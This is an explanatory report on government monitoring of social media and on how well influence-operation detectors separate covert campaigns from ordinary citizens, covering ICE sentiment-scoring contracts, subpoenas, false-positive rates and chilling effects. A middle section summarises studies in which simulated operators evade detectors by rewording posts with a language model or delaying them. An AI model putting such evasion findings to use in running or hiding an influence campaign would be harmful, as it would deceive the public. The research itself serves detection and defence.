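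The final version of ICE's requirements, dated 28 May 2025, also covers criticism of the agency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*, an investigation with the University of California, Berkeley, revealed the document on 1 December 2026. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) added details from federal contract data. ICE wanted a contractor to monitor nine platforms in real time, including Facebook, X and Pinterest, and send daily summaries of negative references to ICE. The contractor also had to score the sentiment of posts about ICE, and follow how often a user posted, on what subjects and in what mood, for periods ranging from days to months. In September 2025, ICE gave the work to Amivero, a Virginia company, under an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years.

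Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposed ban targets this kind of scoring. The practice predates the second Trump administration. The news site 404 Media reported in August 2023 that DHS used a tool to detect "sentiment and emotion" in posts.

The requirements show what ICE asked for, but they are weaker evidence of what Amivero's staff, about 15 people on average, record each day. ICE's August 2025 privacy assessment describes a narrower activity, in which every search starts from "threat-based keywords". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a search for threats to ICE will also return many angry posts, and a contractor instructed to summarise negative references could report all of them. But a member of the public who read about threat keywords would not expect the contractor to log criticism daily.

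Under the assessment, ICE does not notify people whose posts it captures. To stay out of the system, people have to stop posting or limit who can see their posts. *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes this as an opt-out.

Oddly, the Amivero order belongs to ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the agency's employees. The assessment also allows the office to run one-off searches on members of the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that the office had coordinated much of ICE's campaign against online critics. The office's contractors compile dossiers that give a person's workplace, Social Security number and vehicle registration where they can find them. According to YAC News, the office's agents have since tracked critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station. If these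 reports are right, this is a clear case of mission creep, because an office created to check on ICE's employees now keeps files on people who complain about them.

In addition to staff, ICE has paid for monitoring software. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reported a five-year, $5.7 million contract for Zignal Labs software, bought through the reseller Carahsoft. The Tech Buzz's *United States* (2025) put the platform's capacity at more than 8 billion posts a day in over 100 languages, though ICE staff may see far fewer. ICE also paid Penlink $2 million in September 2025 for two products, Tangles and Webloc, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools*. Tangles can try to identify faces in pictures, score the sentiment of a target's posts and put accounts on a watch list. Webloc shows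 which phones were in a place at a given time and where else their owners went. With both, an agent could find an angry post and then trace its author's movements without a warrant. ICE has not published how its agents use the products.

ICE also planned to have contractors, 12 in Vermont and 16 in California, search social media around the clock for leads for deportation raids, according to contracting records that Wired obtained and NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists* describes. ICE was still gauging companies' interest at the time, and the plan may never have gone ahead. The planning documents barred contractors from creating fake profiles or interacting with people online, according to Reader Supported News' *ICE Building Social Media Surveillance Team to Hunt People Down*. DHS agents seem to have more freedom. Common Dreams reported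 that the journalist Ken Klippenstein had published leaked documents on a programme called "masked engagement", in which agents assume false identities online.

### Threats or criticism

DHS defends the monitoring by saying its officers are in danger. It cites increases of 1,300 per cent in assaults on them and 8,000 per cent in death threats since Donald Trump returned to office. When asked, the department did not give the number of death threats, so the rise could be from one to 81 or from 1,000 to 81,000. *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media*, an analysis reposted by Brewminate, found that one ICE press release supported the 8,000 per cent figure with only four examples, including a TikTok video whose meaning was unclear.

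The threats are real, however. In September 2025 a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and hit detainees, and an agency that ignored credible threats after that would be failing its staff. But investigators can follow up on threats without asking for a daily summary of everything negative.

The dispute over threats is sharpest where the government has tried to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The New York Times (2026) reported that by February 2026, DHS wanted platforms to reveal who ran accounts that opposed ICE. The department mostly used administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without going to a judge. The ACLU counts hundreds of these subpoenas to technology companies in a year. Reddit objected to one attempt, arguing that its users were engaged in protected speech.

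The ACLU says the government turned to grand juries after this resistance. Grand juries are panels of citizens that meet in secret to decide whether to bring criminal charges. *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026) reported at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to platforms including Bluesky, X and Meta in a federal inquiry called "Investigation 18". On 16 November the ACLU sued on behalf of four anonymous users and everyone else the inquiry has tried or will try to identify. Judge James Boasberg, who had suspended the visa policy on content-moderation researchers in July, ordered the case unsealed. On 6 January 2027 he will hear the request to block the subpoenas, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

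DHS acknowledges using subpoenas and says they come from investigations into threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). It calls the claim that it is trying to silence people "categorically FALSE". The ACLU alleges a "bad-faith fishing expedition" to collect intelligence on dissenters and punish them, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

One plaintiff wrote "Burn ICE to the ground" after an ICE-related shooting in New York. A search for threat keywords would probably find that post, and an investigator could reasonably wonder whether it was more than rhetoric. Another plaintiff, a college student, aimed an expletive at DHS, ICE and Trump, and it is hard to see what crime those posts could be evidence of. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people under investigation for their posts, told the Wall Street Journal that she had seen "nothing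 that comes close to true threats". Her clients may not be typical, but the newspaper also found in August that prosecutors had brought no charges in the grand jury cases.

### NSPM-7 and the definition of a domestic threat

Trump signed NSPM-7, the memorandum on domestic terrorism, on 25 September 2025, two weeks after Kirk's murder and the day after the Dallas shooting. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as criminal acts that endanger human life and appear intended to intimidate civilians or coerce the government. A president cannot change that definition, but Trump used the memorandum to change where officials should look for terrorists.

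He said the common beliefs behind the violence included "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity", extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. He also told the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate the organisations and donors behind political violence, as well as the people who commit it. In December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi sent prosecutors and the FBI instructions for carrying out the memorandum and named opposition to immigration enforcement among the causes that domestic terrorists pursue.

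Millions of peaceful Americans hold at least one of these opinions. The memorandum doesn't make any of them a crime, and it refers to violence throughout, so an official who read it carefully would still look for a violent act first. But monitoring software searches for words, and an analyst looking for violent anti-capitalists among millions of posts will probably start with the anti-capitalists. The FBI did much the same in the 1960s, when it looked for communists in lawful organisations that shared some of their aims. ICE's criminal investigators may use their tools for terrorism cases, as the Brewminate analysis points out, so a broader idea of terrorism gives them more reasons to search without any change to a contract.

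An operation in Minnesota followed an approach similar to the memorandum's, though nobody has shown that the memorandum caused any particular operation. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, the New York Times reported in August 2026 that DHS had investigated left-leaning groups during the immigration crackdown there. Undercover agents watched meetings in churches, parks and libraries and joined chats on the encrypted app Signal. Officials used administrative subpoenas to get more than three years of financial records from an environmental group and a labour union. Prosecutors showed grand jurors slides describing the groups as part of a conspiracy to impede immigration officers, but had not charged any of the groups.

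## Whether criteria and detectors can tell an operation from ordinary citizens

ICE asked its contractor for daily summaries of negative references to the agency, and a tool with that instruction will collect critics no matter how accurate it is. Supporters of a narrower service say better criteria would prevent this. They need a test that analysts can apply to real accounts and that separates the people running an operation from citizens who argue for the same side.

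Existing rules test four things: who is behind an account, how it behaves, what it posts and what harm may follow. The ABCDE checklist, one of several frameworks that Pastor-Galindo and colleagues list, uses nearly the same headings: actor, behaviour, content, degree (meaning scale) and effect. The French decree combines all four tests. Meta relies mostly on behaviour, and the British unit chose material to read based on its content.

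### What each test needs

To show who is behind an account, an investigator needs evidence of control, such as log-in addresses or device records, and platforms hold most of it. As DiResta (2026) explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, these records could convince Twitter that a network operated from China, but they did not always show who ran it or whether the Chinese government had directed it. Analysts can usually apply this test only at the end of an investigation.

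Platforms can still wrongly link accounts to an operation. In February 2019 Twitter removed 228 accounts from its public list of more than 3,000 that it had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. According to Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019), the correction invalidated central parts of an earlier Bloomberg article about the troll farm's activity in 2017.

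A test based on foreign origin also exempts a country's own government. DiResta's former team at Stanford University investigated covert campaigns by contractors linked to the Pentagon. If such contractors aimed a campaign at Americans, a U.S. office limited to foreign actors could not pursue it.

A test of conduct needs less evidence, since analysts can apply it once they have the posts, the posting times and the links between accounts. Arcom, France's broadcasting and online regulator, favours this approach. Its *Lutte contre la manipulation de l'information sur les plateformes en ligne* (2026) separates work on disinformation, which means identifying false content, from work on manipulation, which mainly means looking for coordinated behaviour and the deceptive use of ordinary features.

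Coordination is not a reliable sign of an operation, because ordinary citizens coordinate too. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that activists can act together without deceiving anyone, while a person running a single fake account deceives people without coordinating. It reports that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. Automation is not a reliable sign either. *It is not all automated and false* (2026), a study of efforts to suppress the #MahsaAmini movement on Persian-language Twitter, notes that disinformation campaigns do not always use bots and that they also hire people.

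Operators can also draw real people into a suspicious network without their knowledge. The accounts in X's data-centre takedown amplified posts by real Americans, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. A detector that links accounts through the posts they share would connect those people to the bots.

Content is the quickest thing to test, because an analyst can judge a post without knowing anything about its author. Schroeder and colleagues consider professional fact-checkers remarkably accurate and consistent, but a fact-checker can establish only that a claim is false, not whether the person repeating it believes it. A search for falsehoods would therefore catch residents who are honestly mistaken and miss the many operations that exploit true material.

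Officials who prefer the conduct test can still end up examining content. Arcom recommends an observatory on manipulation that would also work outside elections and cases of foreign interference, and that might cover topics such as climate disinformation. That would mean reading the wider debate, as the British unit did in its work on Covid-19.

Harm is the hardest criterion to test. Evidence that a campaign changed votes or beliefs appears only after the campaign has run, if at all, so officials have to predict the harm. Predicted harm doesn't separate operators from citizens, because citizens' sincere complaints can damage public trust just as much. The harm test can't help officials find operators, but it can help them ignore trivial operations they have already found, which is its purpose in the French decree.

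### How well detectors perform

Bot detectors' good scores have often not lasted. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) traces modern research to a 2017 study of accounts from an Italian mayoral election. That study found that existing classifiers did much worse on a newer kind of spambot designed to look human.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, measured the same weakness using 20 state-backed campaigns that Twitter had removed and archived between 2018 and 2021. They trained detectors on 12 campaigns and held back the other eight. Their main score, F1, combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation with the share of operation accounts the detector finds. Their tests had equal numbers of operation accounts and genuine ones, so guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect detector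 would score 1.

A detector that used only the text of each account's posts scored 0.88 on the actors in its training data and 0.52 on unfamiliar ones, which is hardly better than guessing. Most of what it had learned was apparently specific to the campaigns it was trained on. IOHunter, which also uses the links between accounts, fell less, from 0.92 to 0.79.

Tian and Rizoiu then built simulated operators that learned to avoid detection, and trained a new detector against them. Some learned to wait longer between posts and share less, as ordinary users do. A detector trained only on the archived campaigns missed 43 per cent of these operators, while the new one missed 15 per cent with no increase in false alarms. The new detector also scored 0.81 on unfamiliar actors. This is good evidence that detectors can keep up with some evasion. Simulated operators that sought the largest audience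 became easier to catch, because they learned the rapid, emotional sharing that had exposed earlier campaigns.

The new detector still wrongly flagged 10 per cent of genuine accounts. The researchers had chosen genuine accounts that matched the campaigns in topic and volume of posting, so the rate across a whole platform would probably be lower. But these are the right accounts to test on if the detector will be used to search one heated debate. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that many benchmarks make detectors look better than they are by picking genuine accounts at random, and recommends testing on people who post as often as bots do but don't coordinate.

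Coordination detectors have a similar problem with campaigns that use language models. In *TeleTwin* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted invented campaigns among the real messages of up to 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, so they knew which channels were fake. They measured each detector by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

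Operators could defeat the older signals with almost no effort by rewording or delaying posts. A search for identical text found copied messages perfectly, but scored 0.36–0.53 once a language model had reworded each post. A search for synchronised posting scored at least 0.95 when channels posted within five minutes of each other, and at most 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours.

A detector that compared posts by meaning did far better. It identified every campaign that published four planted posts per channel per day, including those that mixed English and Russian. At the setting that caught 80 per cent of the fake channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of genuine ones. It did much worse with quiet campaigns, whose channels published one vaguely worded planted post a day. In those cases, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious was fake.

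### Who gets wrongly flagged

When each channel in a quiet campaign also wrote in its own style, the meaning-based detector flagged 16.6 per cent of genuine channels at the same setting. It flagged 30 per cent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and other Arab channels and no Israeli ones. By contrast, a word-matching detector wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of Israeli channels during the first weeks of the Iran–Israel war, though that figure is rough because the sample included only eight Israeli channels.

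These detectors look for similarity, not political opinions, but some communities repeat the same news agencies or official outlets more than others do. An office could therefore use a neutral test of conduct and still produce a list weighted towards one side of a conflict. To check for this, it would have to measure its errors separately for each community, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend, and that requires labelling genuine people by their politics.

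Content classifiers can also be biased against a dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Human labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in, so part of the bias came from the people who had prepared the training data. Those classifiers were looking for abuse, not influence operations, but an agency that scores posts as hostile or friendly could have the same problem.

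The language models that researchers have tested do not reliably spot bots. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, gave Llama 3.1 and Mistral models a few examples and asked them to classify accounts. On one benchmark, 73 per cent of the accounts they called bots were bots, and they found 62 per cent of all the bots. On another, the figures were 58 and 46 per cent. Current models are far more capable and may do better. But even a better model can't get an account's log-in address from its posts, and a well-written post about a hospital gives little clue to who wrote it.

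Detecting AI-written text won't reliably distinguish an operation from ordinary citizens either. VIGINUM acknowledges that such detectors perform unevenly on different kinds of material and that users often have to try several. A positive result would also be weaker evidence of an operation each year, as more residents use chatbots to write posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated an extreme case, a version of Telegram in which a language model wrote for every genuine channel. The simulated genuine channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones, and every detector failed.

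### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. If 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts belong to an operation, a detector that finds 95 per cent of them flags 950 accounts correctly. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000, it flags 9,990 genuine users. Only about 9 per cent of its flags are then correct, although its maker could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy.

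The result depends mostly on the false-positive rate, the share of genuine accounts that the detector wrongly flags:

| False-positive rate | Operation accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | about 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | about 90% |

A detector's high score can be misleading. *Still Out There* (2019) describes a model that looked for Russian trolls among 170,000 other accounts. It had an AUC of 98.9 per cent, but more than one in five of its flags were wrong. If the same trolls had been among ten times as many accounts and the error rate had stayed the same, only about 27 per cent of the flags would have been right.

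In the town with the data-centre vote, 40 of the 4,000 accounts are fake. If the detector that Tian and Rizoiu trained against evasive operators did as well there as in their tests, it would find 34 of the fakes and wrongly flag 396 residents.

Officials can improve these odds without better software by starting from a narrower pool. If one account in ten is fake instead of one in a thousand, the detector that finds 95 per cent of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real ones will be correct in about 91 per cent of its flags. Analysts who start from accounts that earlier evidence ties to an operation will therefore make fewer mistakes than analysts who scan a whole debate. This is a technical argument for requiring a factual predicate, or at least a lead.

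However, the calculation assumes that errors are spread randomly across people, and they aren't. The 260 residents who copied the foreign office's sentence did what a copied-text detector is designed to find, so it would flag nearly all of them, whatever its average error rate.

### Judging groups instead of single accounts

Many analysts judge clusters of accounts because evidence that is weak for one account can be strong for a group. Suppose two unconnected residents share the same link within the same minute on one day in a hundred. The chance that they do so on three given days is one in a million. But 4,000 accounts make about 8 million pairs, so roughly eight pairs would match on all three days by luck. A large, tight cluster deserves attention because 40 unconnected accounts would almost never all match one another by luck.

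Clusters also leave people with less to check. An analyst can't investigate 10,940 flagged accounts, but could examine 50 groups and check whether each group's members use invented names, when they joined and whether they belong to the same real-world organisation. In Tian and Rizoiu's comparison, the two published methods that used links between accounts scored 0.70 and 0.79 on unfamiliar actors, while the best of the four that assessed accounts individually scored 0.65.

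The disadvantage of judging accounts as a group is that an analyst who mistakes a church network or a union branch for an operation misclassifies every member at once. Even when a cluster does contain an operation, most of its members may not be part of it. In the town's cluster of 300, 87 per cent are residents. Analysts therefore still have to judge each account after judging the group.

Successful campaigns make that last step harder. In the Telegram simulation, some genuine channels picked up a planted story from the fake ones and retold it in their own words. In the runs where the fake channels reworded a common message, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged about 65 genuine channels, 11 of which had retold the story. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that a detector is especially likely to mistake the channels a campaign persuades for part of the campaign. They think analysts will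 need evidence beyond similarity, such as an account's history and who influenced whom.

Stricter detection settings wrongly flag fewer ordinary citizens but miss more operations. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* acknowledges that its cautious filtering may overlook weak or emerging coordination, and warns that someone could use such detection methods to suppress dissent.

### Genuine users on official lists

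In April 2018, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury and a chemical attack in Syria, British officials told journalists that Russian disinformation had risen by 4,000 per cent. They named two Twitter accounts, which newspapers called bots. One had posted around 100 messages a day and reached 23 million users, according to STV News' *Kremlin trolls 'ups cyber campaign against Britain'*.

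Both account holders appeared on video to show they were real people. Government sources then confirmed to Channel 4 that neither account was a bot (*How Twitter users were wrongly labelled as Russian bots*). The sources insisted they had only called the accounts suspicious and part of a wider disinformation campaign.

Both users had spread offensive conspiracy theories, and their posts on Syria suited the Kremlin. But people can share the Kremlin's opinions without working for it. The officials based their claim on what the users posted and how much, but readers took it as a claim about who was behind the posts.

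Platforms have made the same mistake with better data. Twitter gave Congress a list of accounts it had linked to the Internet Research Agency, and one belonged to a man named Delaware. He told Motherboard that he lived in Georgia, the country on Russia's southern border, and had tweeted from there for nearly seven years. He suspected that the error was partly due to his location and partly due to a hoax that Russian trolls spread in 2014. Twitter restored his account but would not say whether it would correct the list, as Vice reported in *Twitter Re-Activated an Account*. Reddit also banned several users during its 2018 search for the agency's accounts, and not all of them had provable links to Russia, according to Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018).

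A list can also mix operators and sympathisers on purpose. Hamilton 68, a public dashboard, followed accounts that promoted Russian propaganda in 2017 and 2018. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which ran it, says in its *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard 2017-2018* that some of the accounts were real users and that many were not in Russia. Including such accounts is a reasonable way to study propaganda, but readers of a dashboard of Russian influence could easily assume that everyone on it was Russian.

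Human reviewers will not reliably catch these errors, because people tend to see bots among those they disagree with. The Ukrainian site Texty reported this finding from an Indiana University study in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"). President Zelenskyy and others promoted the viral claim that strikes on Yandex had silenced Russian bots. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found that much of the evidence for it was anecdotes about how social media felt. Analysts who review a cluster need to explain what evidence would have led them to clear it.

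### One case under four rules

Suppose a city plans to close its maternity ward. An office abroad runs 60 accounts claiming that ministers have secretly sold the site. Another 340 people, all real residents, repost the claim because they believe it or want to save the ward. Software links all 400 accounts. The table shows whose posts officials could hold under four sets of rules if this happened in each country.

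| Rules | Before analysts know who runs the 60 | After they know |
|---|---|---|
| French decree | All 400 | The 60, and the 340 until the retention limit |
| FBI, 1976 | Nobody, in a full domestic security investigation | Nobody, unless agents use foreign counterintelligence rules |
| FBI, 2008 | All 400, in an assessment | The 60, while courts disagree about the 340 |
| British policy | All 400 and anyone else whose posts match the search | The same people, for limited periods |

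Under the French criteria, the 340 residents meet neither the test for foreign involvement nor the test for artificial spread, but VIGINUM learns this only after studying them, and officials have mentioned no duty to delete its copies of their posts early. The operation itself might not meet the criteria either, because the closure of one maternity ward may not threaten the nation's fundamental interests. VIGINUM would then have examined the residents while investigating an operation outside its remit.

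The 1976 FBI rules protect the residents best, because nobody in this case has threatened violence. For the same reason, agents could not open a full domestic inquiry into the 60 fake accounts. They could have used their separate counterintelligence rules, as they did with CISPES, but then they might have investigated the residents too.

Under the 2008 rules, suspected foreign involvement would probably be enough for the FBI to open an assessment of all 400 accounts. Whether it could keep records on the residents it had cleared would depend on which appeals court's reading of the Privacy Act applied.

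The British team would search for posts about the ward, so it could also collect posts by residents who opposed the closure but never saw the false claim. Staff would first have to find a link to public safety or national security. If one of the 340 were a city councillor, staff could not refer the councillor's post to a platform, but they could keep it within the usual time limits.

Every rule that lets officials search the debate for the 60 fake accounts also lets them hold records on the 340 residents, at least for a while. Only the 1976 rules exclude the residents from the start, because they keep officials out of the debate. If a platform or an earlier investigation has already identified some of the fake accounts, analysts could search more narrowly for others with the same devices, registration details or invented biographies, and ignore people who had only reposted the claim. An office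 working from public posts alone would often lack that evidence.

Requiring officials to delete the residents' names and posts within a few weeks would help in either case. But an account they had cleared might later turn out to be fake, and they would have to find it again. They would need only the number of residents who reposted the claim to report how far it had spread.

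## How much harm influence operations do, and how much monitoring does

Whether officials should hold residents' posts to find fake accounts depends on how much damage the accounts do and how much people lose when the state reads what they write. Researchers have found weaker evidence that covert campaigns change votes than supporters of detection often assume, and weaker evidence that monitoring silences people than opponents tend to assume.

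### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

Before the 2016 American presidential election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, posed as Americans on Twitter. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and again just before the election, and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds. This let them check whether users who received more Russian posts had changed their minds more.

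The campaign was large in total but small in most people's feeds. Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million American users could have seen at least one Russian post in the eight months before the vote. In the last month, an average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. But 1 per cent of respondents, about 15 people, received 70 per cent of the Russian posts, and at least half received none in any given week of that month. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

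Respondents also gave their positions on eight issues, such as the border wall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had received more Russian posts had not moved towards Trump's positions, and they did not see the candidates as further apart than before. The best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 of a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A study can also find nothing because it is too small. Eady and colleagues checked for this and could rule out anything more than a small effect on all but one of their 18 measures of opinion. In 95 per cent of their simulations, the Russian posts gained Trump less than 0.7 points. To win the election, Hillary Clinton would have needed Wisconsin, which Trump took by 0.77 points, as well as Michigan and Pennsylvania. The result is reassuring about that election, but a shift of 0.7 points could decide a closer one.

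The researchers also do not claim to have shown cause and effect, because nobody assigned the posts at random. The heavily exposed respondents were mostly committed partisans, and the same posts might have affected undecided voters differently. Respondents may not have read every post that appeared in their feeds. The study covered only Twitter, not the hacked emails that American investigators also blamed on Russia.

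### Campaigns since 2016

Most of the recent campaigns with known audiences also reached few people. The Chinese data-centre bots on X drew almost no engagement, and the operations against the French municipal elections attracted little attention. The invented Russian stories about President Zelenskyy got more attention, but that doesn't show they changed anyone's mind. Many people who reposted a story about his yacht may have disliked him already.

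These are also only the campaigns that somebody found. Investigators would not have counted a campaign that persuaded people without being noticed, and platforms removed some of the known campaigns before they could grow.

Romania is the strongest counterexample to the view that such campaigns are harmless. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, two days before the run-off. Declassified intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had unexpectedly come first. The court did not base its ruling on an estimate of how many votes the campaign had changed, so the annulment is not evidence of mass persuasion. But it voided votes that millions of people had already cast. Eady and colleagues warn that a foreign campaign can succeed in this way, by provoking a domestic reaction,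 even if it changes nobody's mind.

Language models may make persuasion easier. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back its human operators. They note that models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory experiments. However, participants in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, while someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's post. Schroeder and colleagues call their account of how AI swarms could harm democracy a set of "conditional claims".

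A study of votes would miss some possible harms. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think it mainly targets the software that gathers training data for language models. If so, its success would depend on what later appears in chatbots' answers, and the low number of human visitors would not be reassuring. They also expect AI accounts to harass politicians, journalists and dissidents until some withdraw from public life. Such a campaign could seriously harm a few people without changing average opinion.

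### Reading and searching after June 2013

Evidence on the effects of monitoring goes back to June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the extent of its internet surveillance. Millions learned then that the government might be watching, so researchers could compare what people read online before and after the revelations.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from keywords listed in a Department of Homeland Security document. Average monthly views fell 19 per cent after the disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

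Traffic can fall for many reasons, so Penney then fitted a trend line to each period. He left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. Views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month. They dropped at once by just under 25 per cent, then fell by about 26,000 a month. English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15 per cent of its traffic in June 2013, which leaves a fall of roughly 10 per cent that the general decline does not explain.

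Penney also compared the 30 terrorism articles most likely to worry readers with 25 articles about domestic security agencies. In his strictest model, views of the terrorism articles fell by 25 per cent and views of the security articles by 7 per cent. He found no significant fall in views of articles about infrastructure or popular articles such as "Breaking Bad". These comparisons are good evidence that something specific to terrorism changed that summer.

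Fear of surveillance may not have been the whole cause. In a simpler version of the model, the security articles lost 19 per cent, though the change was not statistically significant. The gap between the two groups therefore depends partly on the method. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 had probably also sent people to articles about terrorism, and some of the later fall may have been their interest fading. Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

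Other studies found smaller or less consistent effects. Penney cites a study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found about 5 per cent fewer Google searches for sensitive terms after the disclosures. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, described the change as small but definite and limited to the United States, and called it a "wild exaggeration" to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reported that searches returned to normal after a few months, whereas the Wikipedia articles Penney studied were still losing readers more than a year later. *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022) cites later research that did not find a consistent effect across Wikipedia's language editions.

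Experiments could separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the news, because the researcher decides who faces the risk of exposure. Penney cites an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in which participants did not behave more cautiously when embarrassing behaviour might become public online. But they risked public embarrassment, and a student who fears losing a visa may react very differently.

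All of this evidence has limited bearing on influence-operation tools. Penney measured reading, which people expect to be private, while the tools collect posts people chose to publish. People might be more careful about a post because it is tied to a name or account, or less careful because they already expect strangers to see it. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study of Hong Kong's national security law, notes that there is very little large-scale research on self-censorship in online political discussion. Its closest precedent is a study of how Turkish Twitter users changed their posting after the 2016 coup attempt, when the government arrested thousands of people, many for what they had written online.

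Researchers in Turkey and the United States could also compare behavior before and after a sudden event. There is no such event when an office quietly collects posts for ten years. If people become a little more careful each year, comparing one month with the next will not detect it.

### Students and union members in 2025–2026

Recent American surveys report much larger effects. According to EFF, more than 60 per cent of the United Auto Workers members who answered a survey and knew about the government's monitoring said they had changed their social media activity because of it. Among the union's non-citizen members, the figure was more than 80 per cent. For the communications workers' union, it was over 30 per cent. The unions' amended complaint, published by EFF (2026), alleges that many citizens also hold back because they fear making their non-citizen relatives, friends and colleagues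 targets.

These percentages cover only people who had heard of the programme and chose to answer. The unions also used them in a lawsuit, where high percentages would help their case. They show that some members changed their behaviour, and that non-citizens did so more often, but the share of all members who did so is probably lower.

The surveys of international students are small. Stop AAPI Hate, which campaigns against discrimination towards Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, found that 86 per cent of the students it surveyed had changed or restricted their social media presence, partly for fear of surveillance, according to the AAPI Equity Alliance. VnExpress' *Most international students fear for visa status in the US* gives the sample as 87 students at 36 institutions, so 86 per cent is about 75 people.

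Nearly nine in ten international students who answered a survey by International House Berkeley, a student residence, said they were less willing to speak up in class or on social media about subjects such as immigration and global conflict (The PIE News, *US politics drives international student self-censorship*, 2026). Just over 120 of the 600 residents responded, according to a copy of the article on Spill. Worried students may have been more likely to respond.

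People also censor themselves for reasons unrelated to the government. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20. Users were less likely to express their opinions if they had larger audiences, posted rarely or expected little support, and those who did speak often adjusted their views to suit the group. In the Berkeley survey, 68 per cent of students felt safe sharing their views inside the residence, even with people who disagreed. The survey does not show whether they trusted their housemates not to report them to the government or simply not to be unkind.

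Still, some of the fear has an obvious source. The Texas Tribune's *After immigration crackdown, international students in Texas self-censor to protect their education* (2025) reported that the government had abruptly revoked the visas and legal status of more than 250 students in the state. Students who had kept theirs cancelled trips home, stopped going out alone and deleted social media accounts. They may have been reacting more to the crackdown as a whole than to the monitoring of posts, but the two are hard for a student to separate.

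Monitoring therefore seems to silence people most when the office that reads the posts can also punish their authors. France's VIGINUM cannot cancel a visa or arrest anyone, so the American surveys are poor evidence of how French people respond to it. They are better evidence of what could happen if an influence-operation unit passed its files to immigration officers.

### Comparing the two harms

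Influence operations and monitoring both harm mainly small groups, and averages hide this. Suppose one in ten of the residents who post about the town's data centre is a non-citizen, and 80 per cent of those non-citizens stop posting while everyone else continues. The total number of people posting falls by only 8 per cent. The Russian posts of 2016 were also concentrated, but most of them went to strong Republicans, whose votes barely changed. Monitoring can do much more harm to a non-citizen it singles out, as the detention of the Tufts student Rümeysa Öztürk showed.

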